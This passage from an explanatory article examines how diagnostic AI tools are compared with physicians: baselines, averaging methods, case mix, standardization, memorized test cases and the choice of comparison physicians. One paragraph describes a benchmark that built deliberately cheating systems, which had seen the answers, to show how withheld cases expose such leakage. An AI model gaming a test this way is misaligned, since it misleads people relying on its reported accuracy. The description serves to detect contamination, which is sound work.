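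(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

The numerator is 2.93, and the denominator is 7.49 for 1,000 diseases and 4.50 for 50. A tool that suggested the same ten diseases for every patient would therefore have a top-10 accuracy of 39% with 1,000 diseases and 65% with 50.

A skill score measures how much of the distance between a baseline and perfection a tool has covered:

skill = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

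A perfect tool scores 1, a tool that only equals the baseline scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score. A top-10 accuracy of 60% can be respectable or worse than useless, depending on the disease list and the baseline:

| Diseases on the list | Baseline | Baseline's accuracy | Skill of a 60% result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Ten at random | 1% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | Ten commonest | 39% | 0.34 |
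| 50 | Ten at random | 20% | 0.50 |
| 50 | Ten commonest | 65% | −0.15 |

Knowing which diseases are common is part of a physician's skill, not a matter of luck, and a good tool must also account for it. The stricter baseline is still useful for the narrower purpose of estimating how much the tool gains from the patient's findings.

The baseline has to fit the cases in the test. If researchers choose equal numbers of cases of every disease, always naming the ten most common diseases is no better than naming ten at random. The disease frequencies should also come from data outside the test, such as a hospital's earlier records, because choosing the list after seeing the answers makes the baseline unfairly strong.

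When the tool and the physicians diagnose the same cases and give lists of the same length, they have the same baseline, so a skill score cannot change which one ranks higher. With 1,000 diseases and the stricter baseline, for example, accuracies of 60% and 50% become skill scores of 0.34 and 0.18. The score is more useful for comparing results from tests with different disease lists.

Some published tests have very high baselines. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used top-10 accuracy to test seven language models on 158 hospital records covering only nine diseases. A fixed list of those nine would score 100%. A model that has not been told the nine diseases has a much harder task, so a high score can still be informative. But this method could not be used to test a tool built for those nine diseases.

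The baseline can also be high when hundreds of diseases are possible, if a few of them account for most of the cases. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested diagnostic systems on published records of patients with rare diseases. The "less-rare" group, which covered diseases that affect at least 1 in 100,000 people, included 1,167 cases and 81 diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 accounted for 405 of those cases, so a program that gave this answer for everyone in the group would be right 34.7% of the time.

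Eight small language models put the correct diagnosis first in 7% to 41% of a sample of these cases, so the best had a skill score of only about 0.09. In the "ultra-rare" group, the most common disease made up 9.7% of cases, while the best of the eight models was right in 4.6%. These baselines use the number of cases of each disease in the test, which the models were not given. Even so, 41% is much less impressive than it would be if the cases were spread evenly over 81 diseases.

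### Averaging over cases or over diseases

When a few diseases account for most of the cases, a tool's accuracy score can depend more on how the results are averaged than on how good the tool is. Suppose a test has 90 cases of one common disease and one case each of ten rare diseases, and that a tool correctly diagnoses 95% of the common cases and 20% of the rare ones.

Suppose a tool is tested on 90 cases of one common disease and one case of each of ten rare diseases, with an accuracy of 95% on the common disease and 20% on the rare ones. Averaged over cases, its accuracy is (90 × 95% + 10 × 20%) ÷ 100, or 87.5%. Averaged over diseases, it is (95% + 10 × 20%) ÷ 11, or 27%. The first figure is the chance that the tool will be right about the next patient, if future patients resemble those in the test. The second is its expected accuracy on a disease picked at random from the eleven. A hospital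 manager might want the first figure, while a patient with an unexplained illness might care more about the second. Neither average applies to a clinic that sees these diseases in other proportions unless researchers reweight the results.

Jiang and colleagues published both averages. Besides the language models, they tested a "retriever", a conventional program that compares a patient's findings with stored profiles of 8,553 diseases. The table shows how often each system put the correct diagnosis first.

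| | Less-rare, over cases | Less-rare, over diseases | Ultra-rare, over cases | Ultra-rare, over diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small language models | 7–41% | about 10% | 0.7–4.6% | 1.3–4.9% |
| Retriever | 31.4% | 12.7% | 25.6% | 23.3% |

Most of the language models scored around 40% on the less-rare group when scores were averaged over cases, but only about 10% when they were averaged over diseases. The models did well on a few famous diseases with many cases and badly on most of the others. The retriever appears to do worse on ultra-rare diseases than on less-rare ones when scores are averaged over cases, but better when they are averaged over diseases.

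The retriever leads on ultra-rare diseases with both averaging methods. That group has 291 diseases and no single one dominates it, so the two averages are close.

Researchers often call the average over cases "micro" and the average over diseases "macro", but usage varies. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a paper on rare skin diseases, uses "macro" for scores averaged over patients. Its "micro" scores pool all the suggestions, so patients with longer lists count for more. Researchers who report a macro average should therefore state what they averaged over.

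An average over diseases has a serious weakness when many diseases have only one or two cases. A tool's measured accuracy for a disease with one case is either 0% or 100%. If the tool gets that case right, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 2.5% to 100%. Two correct answers out of two narrow the interval only to 16% to 100%. To estimate an accuracy near 20% to within ten points either way, researchers would need about 60 cases of the disease. Many rare diseases may not have 60 published cases.

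The average over diseases has the same weakness. In the example with eleven diseases, changing the answer to one rare case moves the average over cases by 1 percentage point and the average over diseases by 9. Researchers can pool rare diseases and report the tool's accuracy on the group, but if the group has ten cases and the tool gets two right, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 3% to 56%. Readers also can't tell from the pooled figure which rare diseases the tool can recognize.

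Another solution is to limit the number of cases per disease when building the test. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, which tested RaDaR, a language model trained on rare diseases. They sampled up to three cases per disease and report 12,938 cases of 3,727 diseases, an average of more than three per disease, perhaps because the total combines the test's two tasks. With this limit, no famous disease can dominate the result, and the two averages will usually be similar, but the test no longer reflects how often physicians see each disease.

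### Closed answer sets and missing diseases

A physician seeing a new patient has no list of permitted answers, but many tests supply one, either explicitly or through the choice of cases. *DDXPlus* (2022) contains about 1.3 million synthetic patients with 49 possible conditions, and is built around illnesses that can cause a cough, sore throat or breathing problems. Lim and colleagues compared language models on 730 of these patients. Five conditions picked at random from the 49 would include the right one about 10% of the time.

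MIMIC-CDM is a much narrower test, made from the records of 2,400 real hospital patients with abdominal pain. Every patient has appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis. *BRIDGE* (2025) names these four conditions in its instructions and asks the model to choose one, so random guessing scores 25%. *MedGuideX* (2026) also uses MIMIC-CDM cases, but it asks for a diagnosis without listing options and has a language model judge the answer, so its accuracy figures are not comparable with those in *BRIDGE*.

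The open-ended question is closer to practice, but the choice of patients still makes the test easier than diagnosis in an emergency department. MIMIC-CDM has no patients with non-specific pain, so a tool isn't penalised for diagnosing a surgical disease in everyone. In De Dombal's trial in Leeds, such a tool would have been wrong about half the patients.

The instructions given to a tool can also narrow its choice of diagnoses, though less obviously. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, researchers asked ChatGPT-4o which rare disease was most likely to explain a patient's symptoms. This question rules out every common disease, and ruling those out is often the hardest step for a physician. *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (2026) reports that even advanced models for rare diseases cannot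 tell common diseases from rare ones. If so, tests that contain only rare diseases will miss one of these tools' main faults.

Specialized tests may still be fair to both sides. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) compared a tool with nine clinicians on 110 cases covering 12 rare diseases of the nervous system and metabolism, using the same written records for both. The result is informative about those 12 diseases, but the tool and the clinicians might rank differently on the thousands of others.

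Developers can also make a test easier by dropping cases of diseases their tool does not cover, as Miller and colleagues did with INTERNIST-1. They can add these diseases later, but a physician who uses the tool today will also see patients who have them.

Coverage is the share of patients whose disease the tool is able to name. A tool's accuracy over all patients is its coverage multiplied by its accuracy on the patients it covers. Suppose a tool covers 80 of 100 patients and is right about 60 of them, while physicians are right about 56 of the same 80 and 10 of the other 20:

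| Patients counted | Tool | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 whose disease the tool covers | 75% | 70% |
| All 100 | 60% | 66% |

Researchers can publish both lines, as De Dombal's group did. Cases can also drop out of the results because a tool fails to answer. When Jiang and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model, it answered 849 of 939 ultra-rare cases, and the missing ones were harder than average. Its published top-1 accuracy rose from 18.6% to 22.4%, a gain of 3.8 points, but the gain was 1.9 points on the 849 cases that both versions answered. Counting the 90 missing answers as wrong would lower the 22.4% to about 20.3%.

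Language models have no fixed disease list, so nobody can check their coverage in advance. It depends heavily on what the model can look up. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, tested coverage indirectly with 150 cases whose diseases they could not link to Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases. Many of these diseases were probably described recently or indexed poorly. GPT-5.4 ranked the correct disease first in 10.7% of cases when it relied on its training alone, and in 60.7% when it also had medical databases to search and a written diagnostic procedure to follow.

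### Tests on thousands of rare diseases

Rare-disease tests are the hardest for a tool with a long disease list, because random guessing adds almost nothing to the score and many of the diseases have few published cases to learn from. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a review of such tests found that language models working alone ranked the correct disease first in an average of 35.4% of cases.

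DeepRare, a system from Shanghai that combines language models with searches and a database of solved cases, is the best-known recent example. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as ranking 3,134 diseases, so a random first suggestion would be right about once in 3,000 cases. That paper presents a different kind of tool, which sets out the evidence for and against a chosen pair of diseases. The paper rightly avoids putting the two systems in one accuracy table, because a random choice between two diseases would be right half the time.

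The Next Web's *How an AI system beat experienced doctors at diagnosing rare diseases* reports that DeepRare's first suggestion was correct in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for five physicians who each had more than ten years' experience. With so many possible diseases, random guessing cannot explain either score. The lead may not hold for other patients, because DeepRare's accuracy varies greatly between tests. On LIRICAL, a public set of 370 cases, its first suggestion was correct in 52% to 56% of cases with its database of 67,795 solved cases and in 39.5% without it.

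Chen and colleagues tested DeepRare against their own model, RaDaR, on patient records from three Chinese hospitals. DeepRare scored 21 to 35 points lower than RaDaR. The next table gives top-5 accuracy, with DeepRare's figures calculated from the published differences.

| Hospital | RaDaR, full record | RaDaR, coded findings only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
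| Xuanwu | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

The middle column suggests that most of the gap came from the form of the input. Chen and colleagues say DeepRare relies on findings converted into standard terms, and they found that this conversion introduced errors and lost important details. When RaDaR had only the coded findings, it was slightly ahead of DeepRare at one hospital and clearly behind at the other two. A comparison with physicians could go wrong in the same way if physicians read the whole record and the tool received a list of codes.

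Rare diseases also make it hard to keep the answers out of the tool. If only a few patients with a disease have been described, the same article may supply both a test case and the tool's information about the disease. Jiang and colleagues found this overlap in 61% of their ultra-rare cases. Their retriever's top-1 accuracy on the group fell from 49.4% to 25.6% when they removed findings known only from the test patient's own article, and to 5.2% when they removed every finding that the article supported, even if other articles did too. They regard 5.2% as too low and 25.6% as probably too high. The language models may also have been trained on the same articles, and that overlap can't be removed.

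Nguyen and colleagues' system, liteOdyssey, was much less accurate on patients from a clinic than on public cases. On 1,243 public cases covering 722 diseases, it ranked the correct disease first 59.3% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the same language model without the added procedure and databases. On 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, the figures were 20.4% and 16.7%. These patients had 447 different diagnoses, or barely more than one patient per diagnosis on average, so a few well-known diseases could not have raised the score much.

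Both tests let the system name any disease, so the length of the disease list is not the main reason for the fall. The network's patients often had unusual combinations of symptoms, their recorded findings were less complete, and the test on them used a slightly older language model. These patients were also selected for difficulty, and the doctors who first investigated them had diagnosed none of them. The network's own teams had diagnosed them all, and their conclusions served as the reference standard.

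## How case mix changes the result

Overall accuracy depends on which cases are in the test as well as on how well each kind is diagnosed. If researchers sort the cases into types, the relationship is exact:

overall accuracy = (share of type 1 × accuracy on type 1) + (share of type 2 × accuracy on type 2) + …

The researchers fix the shares when they choose the cases. A physician in another clinic will see different ones.

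Suppose physicians correctly diagnose 90% of cases of common diseases and 20% of cases of rare ones, while a tool correctly diagnoses 85% and 60%. If a fraction r of the cases involve rare diseases, the physicians' overall accuracy is 90 − 70r percent and the tool's is 85 − 25r percent. The physicians are more accurate overall when r is below 1/9 (about 11%), and the tool is more accurate when r is above it.

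| Share of rare cases | Physicians | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88.6% | 84.5% |
| 11.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| 30% | 69.0% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 72.5% |

Careful tests of this tool at a family practice (first row) and a referral center (last row) could lead to opposite conclusions. For every 1,000 patients at the practice, the tool would find 8 more of the 20 cases of rare disease than the physicians would, but it would miss 49 more cases of common disease.

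A change in case mix can reverse the ranking like this only if each side is better at one type of case. A tool that was more accurate on both types would score higher with any mix, as long as the physicians diagnosed the same cases. If they diagnosed different cases, it could still score lower. Suppose an improved tool correctly diagnoses 92% of common cases and 60% of rare ones, and its developers test it at the referral center. It would score 76%, below the 88.6% that physicians score in the family practice, although it is more accurate than they are on both types. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

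### Standardizing a result

In *Accuracy and Effects of Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) evaluated a tool that combined machine learning with BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. They ran it on 27,250 records of consecutive inpatients from six departments of Peking University Third Hospital and compared its suggestions with the discharge diagnoses. All the records dated from before the hospital's doctors could see the suggestions, which rules out one source of incorporation bias.

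| Department | Records | Right diagnosis first | In first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) | 4,643 | 62.4% | 80.8% |
| Respiratory medicine | 2,834 | 67.7% | 82.9% |
| General surgery | 5,084 | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Orthopedics | 5,634 | 75.9% | 88.8% |
| Hematology | 3,138 | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| Cardiology | 5,917 | 85.5% | 93.5% |
| All | 27,250 | 75.5% | 87.5% |

The tool's top-1 accuracy was 62.4% in otolaryngology and 85.5% in cardiology at the same hospital. If a hospital had only these two departments, with 80% of its patients in otolaryngology and 20% in cardiology, the tool's expected accuracy would be 67% (0.8 × 62.4% + 0.2 × 85.5%). With the proportions swapped, it would be 81%.

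Researchers can adjust for case mix with direct standardization, a method epidemiologists use to compare death rates between countries whose populations differ in age. Researchers divide the cases into groups, measure accuracy in each group, and choose a standard population, such as the patients of the hospital that wants to buy the tool. They then multiply each group's accuracy by that group's share of the standard population and add the results. Using the same standard population for two studies removes the part of the difference in their overall accuracy that comes from different proportions of cases in each group.

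A large change in case mix does not always change the result much. After the hospital switched the tool on in November 2018, orthopedics grew from 21% to 35% of the records and cardiology shrank from 22% to 13%. Standardizing the earlier results to the new mix gives 74.9%, almost the same as before. Cardiology, where the tool did best, and otolaryngology, where it did worst, both shrank, which had opposite effects on the result.

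The admitting doctors' first diagnoses matched the discharge diagnosis in 70.4% of the same records, five percentage points below the tool. But the tool could use test reports that the doctors may not have had at admission. The paper also gives the doctors' figure only for all departments together, so readers can't standardize the gap to a different mix of departments. And because the tool was trained on nearly ten years of this hospital's records, perhaps including some of those in the test, it might do worse at another hospital with the same mix.

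### Doctorina in Polish primary care

A comparison can be standardized only if both sides' results are broken down by type of case. The Doctorina study of September 2026, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, provides this breakdown.

Clinicians from outside the company wrote the test's 150 synthetic cases in Polish. To set the case mix, the researchers took the most common diagnosis codes in the 2024 data of Poland's National Health Fund and scaled their frequencies down to 150 cases. They left out codes that record only a symptom, so the test has no patients with a stomach ache that is never explained, although family doctors see many of them. The cases also have 127 different disease labels, so at least 104 are the only case of their disease, whereas diseases recur much more often in real primary care.

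Eight physicians (five specialists and three residents) each worked through 30 cases without reference materials, in a single session of about six hours in Warsaw. They questioned a simulated patient by text, as Doctorina did. The language model o3 played the patient, answering from a fixed set of facts. Doctorina's "doctor" component also ran on o3, which may have helped it ask questions that the simulated patient answered well.

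Doctorina named the designated diagnosis in 82.0% of cases, compared with an average of 57.0% for physicians, a difference of 25 points (95% confidence interval 17.7 to 32.7). Its lead over individual physicians ranged from 7 to 47 points. Four general-purpose language models scored between 66.7% and 78.7% on the same cases, also above the physicians' average.

The cases had three levels of complexity:

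| Complexity | Cases | Doctorina | Physicians | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (lowest) | 97 | 83.5% | 63.9% | 20 |
| Level 2 | 38 | 78.9% | 47.4% | 32 |
| Level 3 | 15 | 80.0% | 36.7% | 43 |
| All cases as tested | 150 | 82.0% | 57.0% | 25 |
| Levels weighted equally | – | 80.8% | 49.3% | 31 |

Nearly two-thirds of the cases were at the lowest level. Giving the three levels equal weight lowers Doctorina's accuracy by about one point and the physicians' by about eight, which widens the gap from 25 to about 31 points. A standardized gap lies between the smallest and largest gaps in the separate groups, so Doctorina's lead could range from 20 to 43 points depending on how these levels are weighted, but no weighting could put the physicians ahead.

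The gap may have grown with complexity by chance. The study's confidence intervals for the change in the gap between levels all include zero, so the results are compatible with a lead of about 25 points at every level. If the lead were constant, reweighting would make no difference to it. Equal weighting also relies heavily on the 15 hardest cases. One more correct answer among them would raise the equally weighted accuracy by 2.2 points, but the ordinary average by only 0.7. The data also don't record what made a case level 1 or level 3.

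The exact size of the lead is uncertain for other reasons too. Six of the nine authors, including a co-founder of Doctorina, have ties to the company. The physicians who graded the answers could see which ones came from the tool. Doctorina was run on the cases four times, and its development lead decided that only two of the runs used the right version of the software. The researchers used the one with fewer technical failures as the main result, though the other gave almost the same lead, 23.7 points. The most serious of these problems is that graders could see the source of each answer, but their grading would have to be very biased to create a 25-point gap by itself.

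### Severity within a disease

Standardization corrects only for the groups that researchers define. Two clinics can have the same share of patients with appendicitis, but one may see more advanced or more typical cases. The resulting variation in accuracy is called the spectrum effect.

*Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) set out to explain why many tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. One reason was that researchers had evaluated them on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either clearly pregnant or a companion who is very unlikely to be. The test would seem less accurate in the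 wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

A hypothetical test for bacterial infection can appear more accurate in one study than in another because the patients differ. One study compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. A second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with cold symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the first study's figures, but only 50% based on the second's.

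The effect is common in published research. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests and divided the studies of each test into quarters by how common the disease was among the participants. The odds that a test detected the disease were 47% higher in the top quarter than in the bottom one, and the odds that it correctly cleared a healthy person were 53% lower. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the bottom quarter would therefore have about 85% and 81% in the top quarter. Individual tests can vary much more, with changes of up to 40 percentage points in earlier work cited by the paper.

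Sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease, so adding more of them should not change it. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is partly a stand-in for severity, because specialist clinics receive more patients with the disease, and sicker ones.

Case mix can reverse a comparison between a tool and physicians, even for a single disease. Suppose a tool recognizes 50% of early, vague cases of appendicitis and 95% of clear ones, while physicians recognize 60% and 90%. Suppose also that early cases make up a fifth of appendicitis cases on a surgical ward and four-fifths in a family practice. The tool would then recognize more cases than physicians on the ward (86% versus 84%) but fewer in the family practice (59% versus 66%).

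| Patients with appendicitis | Tool | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical ward | 86% | 84% |
| Family practice | 59% | 66% |

Researchers who tested the tool on the ward and reweighted the results by disease alone would predict an accuracy of 86% for appendicitis in the family practice, which is 27 points too high. They would also reach the wrong conclusion about whether the tool or the physicians are more accurate there. They could divide each disease by severity as well, but the groups would soon have too few cases. Fifty diseases with three levels of severity and two kinds of presentation make 300 groups, and even ten cases in each would require 3,000 cases. It is usually more practical to test the tool on patients like those it is meant for.

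### Where the cases come from

A study that enrolls every patient who arrives during a set period reflects the clinic's own mix of diseases and severities. The usual alternative is to recruit people with and without a disease separately. According to *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text from the University of California, San Francisco, this tends to select people whose condition is more clear-cut than in practice. However, enrolling every patient requires a large sample when a disease is rare. If it affects one patient in 1,000, researchers would have to enroll about 20,000 to see 20 cases.

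Existing records are an easier source of such numbers, but they contain only what someone chose to write down, which can include the diagnosis. For example, CaBot scored 64% on referral letters to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, but on 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis, Buckley and colleagues report that it named the specific disease or gene in only 31% of cases. These cases may also have been harder to diagnose, but much of CaBot's success probably came from picking out the correct diagnosis in letters that already mentioned it.

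The writers of vignettes choose the case mix. Many studies of symptom checkers reuse the same 45 vignettes from 2015. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* reports that they came partly from teaching materials and are split into equal thirds by how urgently the patient needs care. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) lists 26 of the conditions as common and 19 as uncommon. If "uncommon" meant the same as "rare" in the first example of this section, the tool in that example would lead by 74% to 60% on these vignettes, although it would trail in a family practice.

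In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) tested whether the source of the vignettes matters. They took 45 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms, and matched the mix of symptoms to what people typically enter into symptom checkers. Laypeople, symptom checkers and language models then judged how urgently each patient needed care. In all three groups, the odds of a correct answer were 1.5 to 2 times as high on the posts as on the standard vignettes. The ranking of the best apps and models also changed. The study measured judgments of urgency, so it does not show how much diagnostic accuracy would change.

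Researchers can also build the case mix into the vignettes. In *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026) started with 3.2 million assessments from Germany's medical on-call service. They sorted a random sample of 50,000 into groups of similar patients and wrote one vignette for each of 514 groups, which covered 97% of the sample. Each vignette is weighted by the size of its group. The weight gives a rough estimate of how many patients would be affected if a tool got that vignette wrong, so a weighted score is already standardized to the service's patients.

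A single vignette represents about 94 patients in the sample, and the tool is counted as right or wrong for all of them together. The vignettes are designed to describe the typical patient in each group and favor complete information, so they include answers to an average of four more questions than the real assessments did. They therefore reflect the mix of patient groups much better than the variation within each group, and a tool may perform better on them than on the patients they represent.

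### Two tools on three collections

The source of the cases can also affect which of two tools looks better. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* (Fritz, Kleinhans and colleagues, 2022) compared Isabel with Memem7, a program that two of the paper's authors had developed, on three sets of cases. The first set came from a service through which doctors in Afghanistan consult pathologists abroad, the second from Coliquio, a German-language forum where physicians discuss difficult patients, and the third from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The table shows how often each tool suggested the reference diagnosis.

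| Collection | Cases | Memem7 | Isabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 74 | 54% | 30% |
| Coliquio | 46 | 33% | 74% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 50 | 56% | 68% |
| All cases | 170 | 49% | 53% |
| Collections weighted equally | – | 48% | 57% |

Memem7 led by 24 points on the Afghan cases and trailed by 41 on the Coliquio cases. The tools look about equally good in the overall figures mainly because the Afghan collection was the largest. In a test with only the Afghan and Coliquio cases, Memem7 would lead whenever the Afghan cases made up more than 63% of the total.

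Isabel did far worse on the Afghan cases, which were mostly everyday ones, than on the journal's highly complicated cases, so difficulty does not explain the pattern. Vocabulary is a more likely reason, since the Afghan cases consisted largely of descriptions of tissue, such as "cyst wall fibrosed", while the Coliquio cases described symptoms. A tool's accuracy can therefore depend on who wrote the case as well as on the patient's condition.

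Some of Memem7's lead on the Afghan cases may also come from the study's design. One of Memem7's developers was among the pathologists who set the reference diagnoses for those cases. Memem7's lists could be any length, but only Isabel's first ten suggestions counted. Fritz and colleagues also had to drop 31 of the 105 Afghan cases and 78 of the 124 Coliquio cases because they had no agreed diagnosis. Neither the developer's role nor the longer lists can explain why Isabel did so much better on Coliquio, so at least that part of the reversal probably reflects a real difference between the tools.

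Two of the study's authors, both doctors, tried the 50 journal cases and found the diagnosis in 28%, half of Memem7's figure. They did not try the other two collections, so the study can't show whether the tools would also beat them on everyday cases.

### Cases a model has already read

A language model's training data may include a published case and its diagnosis. If so, a correct answer may show only that the model memorized the case. Physicians can also remember cases from journals, but the training data contains far more cases than any physician has read.

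Terms such as "held-out" do not guarantee that test cases were absent from a model's training data. *AI Consilium* (2026) tests models on 190 held-out cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In that paper, the term means that the researchers did not use the cases to calibrate their grading. All the cases were published between 2015 and 2023, so the models could have been trained on them.

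The simplest precaution is to use cases that appeared after the model's training data ended, but an article's date can be misleading. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a search for skin disease reports from 2025 onwards. The researchers removed 96 of the 1,372 reports with a suitable date (7%) because they had been readable online before 2025. Keeping them would have had a limited effect, since a model that was right about 60% of new cases and had memorized every old one would have scored 63%.

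Researchers can also compare a model's accuracy on older and newer cases. Buckley and colleagues did this for CPC cases and found similar accuracy on both, which is the best evidence that memory does not explain the models' high scores on these cases. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, planned the same check for 61 cases, but a sample that small could easily miss a real difference. If the cases split evenly and accuracy was around 80%, the margin of error for the difference could be as large as 20 percentage points.

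Another method is to test whether a model can reproduce the text. Chiu and colleagues gave models the title and first sentence of published case reports and asked for the second sentence. They reviewed the closest answers by hand and found no exact match. *EarlyDx* (2026) describes a similar test on hospital records, in which models were asked to complete radiology reports. An openly available model showed no sign of memorization, but the results for commercial models were too unclear to rule it out. Both tests can miss the kind of memory that matters most here, since a model that can't reproduce a report's wording could still associate an unusual set of symptoms with the right disease.

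Withholding some cases gives a more direct check of whether a tool has already seen the answers. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical recommendations, released 30% of its cases and withheld the rest. The study then built two systems that cheated on purpose. One received the released cases and their answers along with every question, and the other was a small model trained on those cases. Both scored almost perfectly on the released cases and clearly worse on the withheld ones. A large gap of this kind in a commercial tool's results would strongly suggest that it had seen the answers.

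### Hard cases or ordinary ones

Developers have good reasons to test tools on hard cases. Physicians need little help with a typical case of influenza, and if a tool and physicians both diagnose the same 90 of 100 cases correctly, only the other ten can show a difference between them. Buckley and colleagues argue that because CPC cases are unusual, systems like CaBot may be well suited to patients such as those of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network.

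*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* took this approach further by using real patients whose urgency health services had misjudged. The symptom checker was right in 91% of these cases. This is encouraging for a tool meant to catch human mistakes, but it can't show that the tool is better than people, because the researchers selected only cases that the original assessors got wrong, which made the assessors' accuracy zero.

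A milder form of this selection can affect any collection of cases that doctors found hard. Suppose a tool and a group of physicians each diagnose 80% of 1,000 patients correctly, and the tool's errors are unrelated to the physicians'. An editor then publishes the 200 cases that the physicians got wrong. The tool would correctly diagnose about 160 of these (80%). A second group of physicians, who are as accurate overall as the first but share two-thirds of its errors, would correctly diagnose only about 67 (33%). The tool would lead by 47 percentage points on the published cases, even though it and the physicians are equally accurate across all 1,000 patients.

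Journal editors probably prefer cases that surprised someone, even though the hospital's doctors eventually diagnosed the patients. Language models' large leads over physicians on clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases are therefore likely to overstate their advantage on other patients. Microsoft's tool, for example, had different leads on CPC cases and emergency cases.

The main argument against using hard cases is that results on them reveal little about ordinary practice. *AI Consilium* warns against treating results on the journal's cases as a measure of performance in routine care. Like tests made up only of rare diseases, these cases cannot show whether a tool would suggest rare diseases for patients with a cold.

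The right test cases depend on how physicians will use the tool. If it runs automatically for every patient, the test should reflect the clinic's whole case mix. If physicians consult it only when they are unsure, the test should use the kinds of cases they are unsure about. Suppose the physicians in the family practice from the first example are unsure about 50 of every 1,000 patients, and 10 of those 50 have rare diseases. If accuracy on each type of case stays the same, the tool would be correct for 80% of these 50 patients and the physicians for 76%, although the physicians lead by four points across the whole practice.

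In reality, accuracy would change, because a case of a common disease that puzzles a physician is probably atypical. Researchers could measure this directly by enrolling consecutive patients, asking the physicians to mark the ones they are unsure about, and reporting accuracy separately for the two groups. The results for the unmarked patients would also matter, because physicians are sometimes confident and wrong, and a tool that they open only when in doubt cannot correct those mistakes.

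## The physicians chosen for comparison

A physician's accuracy depends on specialty, experience, time, access to books and colleagues, and how the information is presented. A result such as "physicians scored 36%" therefore describes the physicians tested and the conditions they worked under. For example, in Microsoft's tests of its diagnostic tool, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), physicians scored 22% from memory and 36% on the same kind of cases when they could look things up.

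### Microsoft's tool and 21 generalists

MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses up to three tests at a time, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

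In the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues report that a version of the tool with a limited budget for tests was about 80% accurate on 304 CPC cases. A version that ran several panels in parallel and used another panel to choose among their answers reached 85.5%. Both versions ran on OpenAI's o3, which scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and no panel, so most of the tool's accuracy came from the model.

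The physicians and the tool both worked through the cases by typing questions and test orders to a "gatekeeper", a smaller language model that had the whole case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. If they ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the gatekeeper generated a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was off track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

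The 21 physicians practiced in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They tried the 56 most recent cases in random order, completing 36 each on average, and were right 19.9% of the time. The best physician scored 41%, while the older model GPT-4o scored 49.3% without a panel.

Part of that 41% is probably luck. If all 21 physicians had been equally skilled and had each done 36 cases, the luckiest would typically have scored about 33%. When the best physician is chosen after the scores are known, that physician's score will overstate how accurate they would be on new cases.

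The tool scored 80% on all 304 cases, while the physicians scored 20% on only 56 of them. The difference in cases does not explain the gap in scores, because AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set.

Haste might explain a little of it. Nori and colleagues set no time limit, but they asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, or about seven hours on 36 cases. The real patients' doctors had much longer. The physicians in the study asked for about seven tests per case, and those who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, though not consistently.

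### Textbooks and search engines

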